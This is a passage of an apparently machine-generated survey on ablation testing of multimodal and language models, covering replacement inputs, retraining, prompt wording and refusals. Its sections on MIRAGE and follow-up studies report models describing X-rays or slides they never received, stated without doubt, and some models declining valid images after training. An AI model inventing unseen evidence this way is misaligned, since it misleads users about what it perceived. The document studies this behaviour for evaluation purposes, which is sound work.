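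To measure reliance on images, the researchers hid a phrase such as "girl" and had the model predict it from the rest of the caption and either the full image, the image without the matching region, or no image information. The loss, where higher is worse, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word, summed over the hidden words. A word with a probability of 1/8 therefore adds 3 bits to the loss.

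To measure reliance on text, they hid a region of the image and had the model predict what kind of object was in it, given the full caption, the caption without the matching phrase, or no caption. The target was the object detector's probabilities for 1,601 kinds of object, and the loss measured how far the model's probabilities were from the detector's.

Removing the image raised the loss on the hidden words by up to 25%. Removing the caption raised the loss on the hidden regions by 1–10%, and removing just the matching phrase raised it by 0.5–3%. Frank and colleagues conclude that the models use images to predict text much more than they use text to predict images.

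They suspect that the detector's labels are to blame. In the 10,159 cases where they could compare the detector's first choice with the word people had used, the two agreed only 38% of the time. If a model has to learn labels that are often wrong, a caption that names the object correctly won't help it much. The captions still made almost no difference when the researchers scored the models against the human labels, or only on cases where the detector was right. The explanation could still be correct, because the models had already learned from the noisy labels, but only training on clean labels could confirm it. The researchers did retrain models with other changes, such as a different loss and different starting weights, and none of these altered the pattern.

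The choice of replacements may also have contributed. The researchers replaced captions with mask tokens, which had appeared throughout the models' training. They replaced images with average vectors, which were new to the models because training had used vectors of zeros for hidden regions. Unfamiliarity could therefore have raised the loss much more when images were removed than when text was. The 25% and 10% figures also refer to different kinds of loss, so they can't be compared directly.

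The text-only comparison helps tell lost information from unfamiliar input. The original BERT had a loss of 7.44 bits on the hidden words. After further training on the same captions as the multimodal models, with the same number of updates for predicting hidden words, its loss was 5.39 bits. The multimodal models' loss was lower than this with images and higher without them.

The better result with images is good evidence that the models had learned to use them. But the loss of the images' information can't explain all of the rise in the multimodal models' loss without images, because the adapted BERT predicted the hidden words better from the same text, also without images.

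If the models responded to the average vectors in the arbitrary way Hase and colleagues describe, their responses would probably vary with the random seed. Frank and colleagues trained ten versions of each model with different seeds, and for most models the results were almost identical. That is somewhat reassuring, but ten versions with the same design and starting point could share the same bias.

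### Splitting the drop

A model trained without the modality makes it possible to divide an accuracy drop into two parts. Suppose a model scores 80% with photographs and 55% when the tester replaces them with grey squares. A new model of the same design, trained and tested without photographs, scores 68%. Then:

full − ablated = (full − retrained) + (retrained − ablated)

80 − 55 = (80 − 68) + (68 − 55)

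25 = 12 + 13

The 12 points are the image gain, which is how much better this kind of model does when it has photographs in both training and testing. The 13 points are the shortfall, which is how much worse the original model does without photographs than a model that never had any. The two add up to 25 points whatever the retrained model scores, so the split is only informative if that model is trained well. If poor training reduces its score to 60%, the image gain rises to 20 points and the shortfall falls to 5.

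In the ImageNet experiment, the 76.18-point drop splits into a gain of 13.15 points and a shortfall of 63.03. G-Retriever did as well when retrained with a constant in place of its graph token, so nearly all of the drop from zeroing the token is shortfall.

Distribution shift probably causes some of the shortfall, but there would often be one even if grey squares were perfectly familiar. A model that always has photographs in training can get a banana's colour from the image, so training does little to teach it that bananas are usually yellow. A model trained without photographs has to learn such facts to get any of these questions right. When the tester takes the photographs away, the original model hasn't learned facts that the retrained one has. The part of the 13 points that comes from this difference reflects real reliance on photographs.

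The change in accuracy after ablation can have causes other than lost information and unfamiliar input. A grey square used in place of an image may suggest a wrong answer, or the model may decline to answer. Accuracy also varies by chance between training runs, so Hooker and colleagues trained five classifiers for each condition and averaged their accuracy.

Fitting a correction such as MCal to the original model's output can explain part of the shortfall. Suppose it raises accuracy on grey squares from 55% to 61%. The correction can adjust for which answers are common, but it can't add any knowledge about bananas. Apart from any gain due to that adjustment, the 6 points come from evidence that the model had already extracted from the text but the grey square had obscured. The other 7 points remain unexplained.

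### Why retraining answers a different question

Hooker and colleagues ran the ImageNet experiment as part of a method called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It tests explanation methods that rank the pixels of an image by their importance to a model. ROAR replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trains new classifiers from scratch on the result, and measures their accuracy. It repeats this for several fractions of the pixels, from 10% to 90%. If a ranking is good, accuracy should fall faster than when the same number of pixels is removed at random. Many popular methods did no better than random removal.

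Retraining makes the damaged images familiar, but it also produces a different classifier from the one the explanations were about. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or others may have carried the same information. *GANMEX* (2020) is more explicit that ROAR's results reflect which features matter in the dataset more than which ones matter to a particular model.

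A small example from the ROAR paper shows how much the effects of lost information and unfamiliar input can differ. ROAR trained a linear model on data with 16 inputs, only four of which contained any information about the answer, then removed the uninformative inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it didn't fall until all twelve uninformative inputs were gone and the removal of informative ones began. ROAR uses the example for a different purpose, concluding that the test without retraining gives the wrong result.

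But the formula for the data adds the same random disturbance, at different strengths, to all 16 inputs, so a model can use the twelve uninformative inputs to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The best linear model does this. When the tester removes the twelve, the subtraction no longer works and accuracy falls. The original model therefore relied on the twelve inputs, although a retrained model can do the task almost as well without them, because it can cancel the disturbance using only the other four.

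Finding out whether a hospital's existing model uses its scans requires testing that model, even though some of the drop in accuracy may come from unfamiliar input. Retraining without scans is better for deciding whether to collect them for the next model. If both experiments are possible, it is best to report the full, ablated and retrained accuracies, so readers can work out how much of the drop comes from lost information and how much from unfamiliar input.

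### Checks before trusting a drop

The simplest precaution is to use a replacement that was also used in the model's training, which for BERT-like models is usually the mask token. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing the same words. On a set of film reviews, inserting vectors of zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than inserting mask tokens did. Filling the gaps with likely words from another language model produced the most natural-looking text but was often among the worst methods, more than 10 points behind the best. Hase and colleagues treat such differences as a sign that the input is unfamiliar to the model, but likely words can also add false evidence, much as a mismatched photograph does.

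A model's training procedure can show which replacement inputs are familiar to it. Vectors of zeros would have been more familiar than averages to the models in Frank and colleagues' study, but zeros were disastrous for G-Retriever. Many multimodal chat models train partly on text without images, so leaving the image out may be more familiar to them than a grey square.

Anyone who can train the model can use modality dropout to make the replacement familiar. This means randomly swapping each modality for its intended replacement in some of the training examples. Similar methods work well for parts of an input. When Jain and colleagues trained ResNets on images with half the patches removed, the networks became much less likely to change their predictions under masking. The extra training examples that Hase and colleagues used lowered accuracy on intact text by 0.7 points and raised accuracy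 on ablated text by up to 22.9 points. They also nearly eliminated the differences between the replacements tested.

If a model is retrained with modality dropout, the ablation result applies only to the retrained model. Dropout trains a model to work from the text alone, so it may rely on images less than a model trained without dropout. It is therefore best to decide whether to use dropout before training the model that people will use, rather than adding it later to a copy for the test.

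A tester who can only send inputs can still find out how the model answers when it has neither the question nor the image. For multiple-choice questions, the tester can replace the real question with "Which option is correct?", send it with the grey square and four options, and repeat this with the options in different orders. Suppose the model picks C 70% of the time in this test, 55% of the time in the actual ablation, which uses the real questions and grey squares, and 26% of the time when it has the photographs. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four options, the model must get at least 30% of the ablation questions wrong, however much it knows from the text, because it picks C 55% of the time and C is right only 25% of the time.

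The next step is to run the same questions without any image. If the model now picks C 30% of the time and its accuracy rises from 55% to 64%, at least 9 points of the original drop came from the grey square.

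## What the model is told when an input is missing

Deleting an image avoids the false evidence that a grey square or a wrong photograph can add, but the question usually still refers to the image. A chat model asked "Which bone is broken in this X-ray?" without an X-ray may refuse, ask for the image, guess from the text, or describe an X-ray it never received and answer from that. If only the right option earns credit, a model that refuses or asks for the image gets none, while one that guesses or invents a description gets credit whenever its answer happens to be right. Two models equally able to answer from the text alone can therefore get very different ablated scores.

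### How refusals inflate reliance

The model in the earlier example answered 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly with photographs and 600 without them. Suppose a new version has the same knowledge but refuses to answer 400 of the questions when the photograph is missing, including 200 it would have guessed correctly. It now gets 400 right without photographs, so the drop is 40 percentage points instead of 20, and counting refusals as errors has doubled the model's apparent reliance on photographs.

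Leaving out the refused questions overcorrects. Suppose that, with photographs, the model gets 300 of the 400 refused questions right and 500 of the other 600. On the 600 questions it answers in both conditions, accuracy falls from 83.3% to 66.7% without photographs, a drop of only 16.7 points. This comparison omits the questions for which photographs mattered most. If the tester asks those 400 questions again without photographs and explicitly allows guessing, the model gets 200 right, and the drop across all 1,000 questions is again 20 points.

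Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*, had this problem with questions from Japanese licensing exams for 11 healthcare professions. They ran 20 models on 2,579 questions with and without the images. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini refused more than a handful, leaving the answer blank and explaining that the figure was missing. The researchers asked 746 refused questions again with permission to guess, then calculated the accuracy drop in three ways:

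| Model | Questions refused | Drop, refusals count as wrong | Drop, refused questions left out | Drop, refusals get the accuracy of the guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 22.9 points | 17.0 points | 20.1 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 20.3% | 23.1 points | 12.2 points | 18.1 points |

GPT-5 mini has the largest drop of all 20 models if refusals count as wrong, the third largest if the guesses are filled in, and the sixth largest if the refused questions are left out. Xun and colleagues count refusals as wrong in their main results. They call this the most conservative choice, and it also produces the highest estimate of reliance.

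Judging by the figures, the guesses were right about 25% of the time, close to the 20% that the researchers expected from random guessing. The researchers conclude that the models refused because they couldn't answer. If so, these questions do require their images, and leaving the questions out makes the measured drop too small. Replacing the refusals with the guesses is the fairest way to compare these models with models that always answer.

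Refusals can even create apparent reliance where there is none. In *OneScene-Bench*, Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) asked 300 yes/no questions about whether two pictures were consistent with a single scene. Gemma-4-31B scored 50.3% with the pictures, about what guessing would score. Without them, it refused all 300 questions and scored 0%. The 50-point drop looks like reliance on the pictures, even though they had not helped the model do better than guessing.

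On another 300 questions, about which of two objects was closer to a third, Gemma's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 1.7% without pictures because it refused to answer 293 of the questions. Three other models never refused and scored between 54.7% and 63.7% without pictures. If Gemma had guessed as well as they did, its accuracy would have dropped by between 23 and 32 points instead of 85. Its refusals also depended on the type of question, since it answered counting questions without pictures and got 34% of one set right.

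### Phantom-0 and the mirage rate

*MIRAGE* measured how often models describe images they never received. The researchers wrote a set of 200 open-ended questions called Phantom-0, with ten questions in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates and satellite pictures. They sent the questions without images, and the prompts gave no hint that anything was missing. The paper defines a mirage as an answer that describes nonexistent visual content without expressing doubt about it.

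When no image was provided, the tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, still described one more than 60% of the time on average. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations, raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them. A line stating that the message had one attachment also raised it. The same companies' chat apps reported missing images more often than the models did through the programming interface, so results from one may not apply to the other.

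The exact rates depend on a rather loose judging rule. GPT-5 read each answer and decided whether it mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty, and every other answer counted as a mirage. Nobody checked that the answer described an image, so a bare "yes" would count, but an answer that invented a detailed scan and then added "but I'm not certain" would not. The examples leave little doubt that the behaviour is common, but these rates can't be compared with rates measured under a different rule.

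A high mirage rate has one advantage in an ablation. The model attempts nearly every question, so few refusals distort the score. But its answers may not depend on the question. Several of the models that Lan and colleagues tested answered "no" to all 300 yes/no questions when there was no image, and LLaVA-OneVision-2 answered "yes" to every consistency question in *OneScene-Bench*, with or without pictures. Each scored 50% because half the right answers were "yes".

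### Mirage-mode and guess-mode

*MIRAGE* also compared two ways of asking GPT-5.1 benchmark questions without their images. In mirage-mode, the researchers told the model to answer based on the image and didn't mention that it was missing. In guess-mode, they added that the image was missing, asked for a best guess, and told the model to write down its reason.

In mirage-mode, GPT-5.1 answered 44% of the questions correctly on MicroVQA (microscopy), 44% on MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and 48% on MMMU-Pro (academic subjects). With images it scored 61.5%, 65.5% and 76.0%. Its accuracy was lowest in guess-mode on all three benchmarks. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it scored higher in mirage-mode on 23, higher in guess-mode on five, and the same in both on two.

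The researchers infer from the model's answers that it has at least two operating regimes. In one, the model is told that the image is missing and answers cautiously, using only the obvious clues in the question. In another, it behaves as though there were an image and also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that they did not identify the mechanism.

The score may have dropped for simpler reasons, because the added text changed several things at once. A model told that the image is missing may hedge between two options or decline to choose, which counts as wrong. If invited to guess, it may reason for less time. If asked for reasons, it may put its answer somewhere the scoring software doesn't check. The guess-mode prompt was also contradictory, because it still contained the instruction to answer based on the image.

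All of this is easy to test. Counting refusals in each mode would show how much hedging matters, and comparing reasoning token counts would show whether the model thought for less time. Reading the answers the software marked invalid would reveal any formatting problem. The most informative experiment would add the new instructions one at a time.

Another result in the paper gives some support to the two-regime idea. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's image-free accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, so the model had probably learned something about how these benchmarks work. But GPT-5.1's prompts named the benchmark in both modes. The result also shows that a few words in the prompt can change an image-free score even without revealing that the image is missing.

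Describing an imaginary image doesn't give a model any new evidence. Suppose that 70% of the X-rays that accompany a certain question show a broken wrist. A model that makes up a typical X-ray for this question will describe a broken wrist and answer "wrist", which is the same answer it would give by picking the most common one. The description makes the response read very differently, but both answers rest on the same knowledge of which answers are common.

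Whatever the cause, the choice of prompt affects the measurement. Guess-mode would have made GPT-5.1 look more reliant on images than mirage-mode did, and would have made the benchmarks look harder to solve from the text alone.

The full and image-free runs also used different reasoning settings, which weakens the comparison between them. The researchers set GPT-5's reasoning effort to "high" with images and "medium" without them, because at the high setting it sometimes got stuck in endless loops when there was no image. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the settings on the datasets they checked. If the lower setting did reduce accuracy, the image-free scores are too low, and the paper understates both the mirage score (image-free accuracy divided by full accuracy) and its main claim.

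### Replies and replications

In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Marcus endorsed the study and took its chest X-ray result as a sign that something is deeply wrong. Other researchers have since looked for the same behaviour in more models and with other questions.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) includes 28 text-only runs of 1,116 questions each. Only 9.2% of the 31,248 responses explicitly stated that necessary image evidence was missing. This count excludes empty outputs, technical errors and general refusals, because none of them shows that the model detected the missing evidence. The accuracy scores still count all three as wrong, including 500 refusals by Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting.

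Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions, each with a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. Depending on the model, between 45% and 88% of the answers were mirages. The judge had a caption of the image the model received, so an answer that pointed out or described the wrong image did not count as a mirage. Another experiment, without images, recorded answers, explicit refusals and empty outputs separately, and GPT-5.5 returned nothing in 79% of runs. Scoring those empty outputs as errors would make GPT-5.5 appear to rely very strongly on images.

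*Detect Before You Leap* (2026) reuses the judge's question from *MIRAGE* for blank, noisy and unrelated images. However, its basic prompt instructs the model to give no explanation and, where there are options, to answer with only a letter. A model that follows these instructions cannot report that the image is blank, so a reply of "B" counts as a mirage even if the model detected the problem.

Ahmed and colleagues also offer an explanation of why models answer without images. Training normally minimises the loss on the right answer, calculated as for the hidden words in Frank and colleagues' study. Let *A* be the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the image. The average loss of the best model that ignores images exceeds that of the best model that uses them by

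I(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

where H is the uncertainty about the answer that remains when the model knows whatever follows the bar. The difference is the information that the image adds to the question. If "yes" is right for 90% of yes/no questions and the image always settles the matter, it is 0.47 bits per question. If the question already gives the answer away, it is zero, and training has no reason to prefer a model that looks at the image.

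If every training question comes with its own image, the training data has no examples of what to do without one. This would explain why some models refuse to answer when the image is missing and others invent an answer. It doesn't show that any particular model ignores the images it does receive.

One solution is to train models to decline when the image is blank or wrong. In 15 training runs, this reduced the mirage rate to between 3% and 18%. It also made the models decline some valid images. Across four runs of a single model, the share declined ranged from 3.5% to 25%.

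Training a model to decline when images are missing makes the usual ablation useless for measuring how much it depends on them. The model will score close to zero without images, even if it could have answered many of the questions from the text, so the drop in accuracy mostly measures how well it learned to decline.

Researchers have not settled on one prompt for when an input is missing. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) deliberately did not tell models that the images were missing, citing the guess-mode result in *MIRAGE*. *DRScaffold* (2026) told models that they could not see the image but should still pick the most likely option. This choice could explain part of any difference in results between two such studies.

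### Answering from the remaining modality

A model given a video without its sound may still infer the sound from the picture. For *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025), Chen, Chakka and colleagues collected 658 clips in which a visible object makes a single clear sound. They asked models to choose the class that best described either the sound or the picture, then replaced the soundtrack with silence or the frames with black.

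Gemini-2.5-Pro identified the sound in 60.37% of the intact clips and 95.55% of the silent ones. If its reliance on sound were measured by how much accuracy fell when the sound was removed, the result would be −35 points. But the question has no right answer when the clip is silent, and the model had to choose a class anyway. It could, for example, see a dog and infer barking.

The researchers therefore added the option "None of the above", which is the right answer when the relevant modality is missing. The models chose it this often:

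| Model | Black frames, question about the picture | Silence, question about the sound |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 47.42% | 3.79% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 3.04% | 1.06% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 15.05% | 11.71% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 10.94% | 9.86% |
| ChatBridge | 55.77% | 37.69% |
| PandaGPT | 11.25% | 0.61% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B after extra training | 90.27% | 0.00% |

(The paper calls the Gemini Pro model 1.5 in these results and 2.5 next to identical scores elsewhere.)

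Chen and colleagues write that Gemini-2.0-Flash answered from the remaining modality in more than 95% of trials. That figure applies only to this model. ChatBridge chose "None of the above" for more than half of the black videos. The claim also rests on the assumption that a model that doesn't abstain is using the other modality, but it could be picking a class at random. PandaGPT, for example, often failed to produce coherent answers when the frames were black.

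The researchers trained the extra-trained model on clips with matching and mismatched sound so that it would use the modality the question asked about. It never abstained on silent clips, and they attribute this to the model still inferring sounds from pictures. But without the "None of the above" option, it gave the sound that matched the picture in only 16.17% of silent clips, down from 54.39% before the extra training. If it behaved similarly with the option present, it did not infer most of its answers from the picture.

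### A protocol

For a multiple-choice test with images, five runs are enough to separate these effects:

| Run | Image | Sentence added to the prompt | "Cannot tell" as an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | Yes | None | No |
| Mirage-mode | No | None | No |
| Guess-mode | No | "The image is missing. Choose the most likely answer." | No |
| Abstention | No | None | Yes |
| Abstention control | Yes | None | Yes |

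All other wording should stay the same, along with the reasoning effort and the output length limit. If one prompt asks for reasons, they all should. Phrases such as "based on the image" are best left out of every prompt, because they contradict the sentence added in guess-mode. The exception is a test of a finished product, which should use the product's own prompt.

The tester should sort the outputs into right answers, wrong answers, statements that the image is missing, other refusals, and empty or unreadable outputs. Publishing all five counts lets readers recalculate the accuracy drop under a different scoring rule. In guess-mode, the model usually answers the questions that it refused in mirage-mode, and the tester can substitute these answers for the refusals.

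If the mirage-mode and guess-mode scores differ, the write-up should report both. The higher score matters more for testing the claim that a benchmark cannot be solved without images, because success in either mode is enough to refute it. That score should come from one whole run, since picking the better of two answers to each question would inflate it with lucky guesses.

Models don't always use a "cannot tell" option when they should, as Lan and colleagues found with "unknown". The control run, which includes the images, shows whether a model also uses the option when it shouldn't. If a model chooses "cannot tell" for 30% of the questions without images and 28% with them, its abstentions have little to do with the missing image.

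## Ablating text, numbers and structures

Most of the tests so far removed an image and kept the text. Text is harder to ablate because it states the task as well as supplying evidence. If a tester deletes all the text that comes with an X-ray, the input no longer specifies whether to name a bone or count the ribs. The model's score collapses, but that doesn't show how much evidence the text contained. The tester therefore has to remove one part of the prompt at a time.

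### The parts of a prompt

| Part removed | What the removal tests | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | How far the score depends on the way the model is told to work | Replies may no longer suit the scoring software |
| Question | Whether the options and other inputs give the answer away | The model has to guess the task |
| Answer options | Whether the model can produce the answer without a list to choose from | Guessing almost never works, and a letter is no longer a sensible reply |
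| Context, such as a patient's history | Whether the model uses the background facts | The question may refer to facts that are gone |
| A single cue word | Whether that word gives the answer away | The question may become ambiguous |

Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams*, removed the question, the options and the image in turn. Their 473 four-option questions come from the local and national rounds of the US National Chemistry Olympiad, and each has an image, such as a chart, a molecule or a piece of apparatus. Subtracting the losses they report from the full scores gives these accuracies for two of the models:

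| Model and round | Full input | No question | No options | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, local | 87.7% | 59.3% | 44.1% | 51.9% |
| o4-mini, national | 87.7% | 60.6% | 49.8% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, local | 77.9% | 47.0% | 41.1% | 44.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, national | 78.2% | 51.1% | 45.5% | 37.3% |

Removing the question text causes large losses in accuracy, which Cui and colleagues take as confirmation that the text is fundamental. But o4-mini still gets about 60% right without it, 35 points above chance. When the answer options are four concentrations and the image is a titration curve, it is fairly easy to work out the question. The exams have also been public for years, so the models may have memorized some of them.

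The results without options are harder to interpret. The standard prompt requires a letter from A to D, and the scoring counts any other reply as wrong. If the prompt and scoring stayed the same, a model that wrote the correct concentration got no credit, so the scoring caused part of the drop in accuracy. But o4-mini still scored well above the 25% expected from random letters. It may have memorized the answers, or the images may also contain the options. In one of the paper's examples, a question about a molecule's three-dimensional arrangement, the image seems to show the candidate molecules, so deleting the written options would remove very little information. A cleaner test would use only questions whose options are not in the image and would grade written answers.

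The paper's abstract highlights cases in which removing the image improves accuracy, and treats them as a sign that models combine vision and language badly. The example in the text is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which gained 2.4 points on the local round. This could easily be due to chance, since it is a net gain of five questions out of 204 for a model that scored only 30.9% to begin with.

Changing the instructions affected GPT-4.1-mini's score more than removing the image did. On the local round, the model scored 48.3% when told to answer directly and 74.6% when told to solve the problem step by step first. On the national round, the scores were 51.6% and 71.4%. Removing the image lowered its score by 9.3 points on the local round and 15.6 on the national round. These image results appear to come from the direct prompt, and the model may well use images more when it solves the problem step by step.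 Repeating the image ablation with the step-by-step prompt would be worthwhile before drawing conclusions about how much this model relies on images.

### A cue word in surgical questions

*SurgCheck* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of single words in questions about gallbladder operations. The original questions name the instrument, as in "What action is the bipolar performing?" Bipolar forceps seal tissue with an electric current, so the name strongly suggests the answer. A neutral version of each question has the same answer but replaces the name with "tool" and identifies the tool by a red box, an arrow, its position in the frame, or a description such as whose hand is holding it.

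The researchers fine-tuned five models on the original questions. With neutral wording, the models' accuracy fell by 3.7 to 8.0 points. These averages probably understate the effect, because three of the eight question types contain no names to remove and so are identical in both versions.

For one of the models, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, they also removed the images:

| Type of question | Original wording, image | Original wording, no image | Neutral wording, image |
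|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 79.4 | 72.6 | 29.7 |
| Target (what the tool is acting on) | 52.6 | 47.8 | 36.9 |

(The text of the paper calls these scores accuracy, but the figure calls them F1, a measure that balances missed answers against false ones.)

The 72.6 without images is strong evidence, because the image adds only 6.8 points to the score on actions once the question names the tool. The 29.7 is more ambiguous. Shin and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of linguistic shortcuts, but the model had trained only on questions that name the tool, so the neutral wording was also unfamiliar. The model may have failed to recognize the tool, failed to connect the red box with the question, or responded badly to a new kind of sentence.

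Models without surgical fine-tuning showed no such dependence on wording. Three of the four tested lost between 0.36 and 3.44 points with neutral wording, and PaliGemma2 gained 1.15. However, none of them scored above 29% on either version, so their scores had little room to fall.

Training a model on both wordings would remove most of the unfamiliarity. The study also lacks a condition with neutral wording and no image, which would show how much the image adds to the neutral questions. A score of 25 on actions in that condition would mean the image adds less than 5 points, while a score of 5 would mean it adds almost 25.

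Using the cue word isn't necessarily a fault, because a surgeon who asks about the bipolar has given the model real information that a good answer should use. The results count against a claim that the model can visually recognize what the tool is doing, but not against one that it answers such questions correctly.

### When titles make the answer worse

Deleting text can also raise accuracy. *PURE* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell if two online shop listings are for the same product. In one task, the model gets the images and titles of both listings and chooses the rule that makes them different products, or answers that no rule applies. Ten models averaged 61.2% on 139 questions. Removing the images lowered the average to 43.7%, but removing the titles raised it to 69.4% and improved all ten models' scores.

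The explanation that You and colleagues give is that models mistake harmless differences between two sellers' titles for real differences between the products. Splitting the results by the right answer supports this, but it also shows what the average hides:

| Right answer | Questions | Full input | No titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule applies | 76 | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Visible structure differs | 49 | 75.1% | 74.3% |
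| Titles refer to different products | 6 | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| Bundles contain different items | 8 | 78.8% | 58.8% |

(The question counts are the ones that fit the percentages.)

The entire 8.2-point gain from removing titles comes from pairs that are the same product. Average accuracy rises because these pairs make up more than half the questions. If each of the four answers were correct equally often, removing titles would lower accuracy from 72.2% to 54.5%. The gain therefore depends on the mix of questions at least as much as on how the models read titles.

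Two features of the test probably increase the gain. Without titles, nothing supports the option that the titles refer to different products, so every question about a matching pair has one fewer tempting wrong answer. You et al. also built the benchmark from pairs that two other matching systems had both misjudged, so matching products with misleading titles are probably more common in it than in an ordinary shop.

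The researchers repeated the ablation on two other tasks. When models extracted a product's attributes from its image and title, removing the title lowered scores by 23.0 points and removing the image lowered them by 14.7. When models looked for conflicts between two listings, removing the titles raised accuracy by 2.7 points, but that is only about one more correct answer per model out of 41 questions.

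### Replacing numbers

Suppose a patient's temperature over four days was 36.8, 37.4, 38.9 and 39.2 °C. A tester can replace these values in at least five ways:

| Replacement | What the model gets | What it tests | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Whether the values matter at all | Zero may be impossible or may mean something |
| Averaging over patients | 37.1, 37.1, 37.1, 37.1 | Whether this patient's values matter | The average may suggest that the patient is healthy |
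| Shuffling in time | 38.9, 36.8, 39.2, 37.4 | Whether the order matters | The new order suggests a different illness |
| Swapping between records | 36.6, 36.7, 36.5, 36.6 | Whether the answer follows the values | The values may contradict the rest of the record |
| Rounding | 37, 37, 39, 39 | Whether small differences matter | Rounding can carry a value across a medical threshold |

Zeroing is the easiest ablation to program and often the most misleading. A zero in an image is a dark or grey pixel, but a zero among measurements can be a real value. Zero rainfall means a dry day, and a bank balance of zero means the customer has no money.

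*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect clearly in tests of VAD, a system that plans a car's path from camera images and numbers describing the car's own state, such as its speed and acceleration. VAD isn't a language model, but any model that takes numbers faces the same problem. The path error is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took over the next three seconds.

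| Input | Path error | Collisions | Paths that hit the curb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Blank cameras | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the car's state dominates the plan. This correctly describes how the output responds, but the 6.16 m is a poor measure of how much the state contributes to accuracy. With the speed set to zero, VAD still receives a speed, that of a stationary car, and so plans to stay where it is. The curb score improves because a car that hardly moves rarely hits the curb.

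Versions of VAD trained without the car's state give a more useful comparison. The state enters the model at the planning stage and at an earlier stage, which builds a map of the surroundings from the cameras. The error was 0.72 m without the state at the planning stage, and 1.25 m without it at either stage. This suggests that the state improves the plan by about 0.9 m, compared with the 5.8 m implied by zeroing the speed. Removing the state only from the planner would have shown an improvement of just 0.35 m, because the model still received it at the earlier stage.

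A small network that received only the car's state and the driving command had a path error of 0.35 m, slightly better than VAD with its cameras. Almost three quarters of the test data is straight driving, where continuing at the current speed usually works, so a model can do well on path error without cameras. But blanking VAD's cameras raised its collision rate by more than 60% and its curb rate by half. The researchers' statement that planning stays largely unaffected fits the path error much better than the collision and curb rates.

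### Units and column names

Deleting a number usually leaves its label behind. Doctors measure troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, mainly when they suspect a heart attack, so a model can infer that suspicion from the row "Troponin: __ ng/L" even without the result. Units can reveal the country or the laboratory, and a flag such as "high" partly reveals the deleted value.

It helps to run the ablation twice, once with only the values removed and once with the names, units and flags removed too. Any difference in accuracy between the two runs comes from these labels. A third run can keep the values but rename the columns "Variable 1", "Variable 2" and so on. A large drop in accuracy would show that the model depends on being told what the numbers measure, as it should for most medical questions.

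Converting the units correctly is a good control. A blood glucose of 90 mg/dL is the same as 5.0 mmol/L, so the right answer stays the same. If the model's answers change anyway, some of the effect of any other numerical ablation may come from the numbers looking unusual.

### Removing the language model is a different test

Many forecasting systems feed a series of numbers through a language model to predict the next values. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) tested three of them, Time-LLM, OneFitsAll and CALF, by removing the language model or replacing it with a single small layer, then training the rest on the same data. This is a component ablation, which removes part of the network, whereas an input ablation removes some of the inputs and leaves the network unchanged.

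Thirteen datasets and two measures of error gave 26 comparisons per system. At least one of the simpler versions beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. On weather data, Time-LLM had 6,642 million parameters and took 3,003 minutes to train, while its simpler versions averaged 0.245 million parameters and about two minutes. The systems used GPT-2 and the first LLaMA models, so the result doesn't cover newer language models, but it is good evidence that these three designs gained little from the language models they used.

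It would be a mistake to read this as evidence that the systems ignore their numerical input. Tan and colleagues also shuffled the input series, and shuffling it completely raised Time-LLM's error by 51.8% on hourly data from electricity transformers. Without the language model, the same shuffle raised the error by 56.0%. Both versions depend heavily on the order of the numbers. (The paper's introduction states that shuffling caused no appreciable change in performance, but its own results show that the change was large and merely similar in both versions.)

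The similarity doesn't hold on every dataset. On weekly flu data, completely shuffling the input raised Time-LLM's error by 99.0%, compared with 73–77% for the three simpler versions, and Time-LLM was also the most sensitive to the other three ways of disturbing the input. This may not mean much, since the dataset has only 966 weeks, but it does not fit the conclusion that the language model makes no difference to how the system handles order.

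A component ablation also has to keep the rest of the system the same. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that removing the language model while changing the encoder, preprocessing or tuning budget means testing a different system. Tan and colleagues avoided most of this problem by leaving the other parts in place and retraining them.

### Does text help a forecast?

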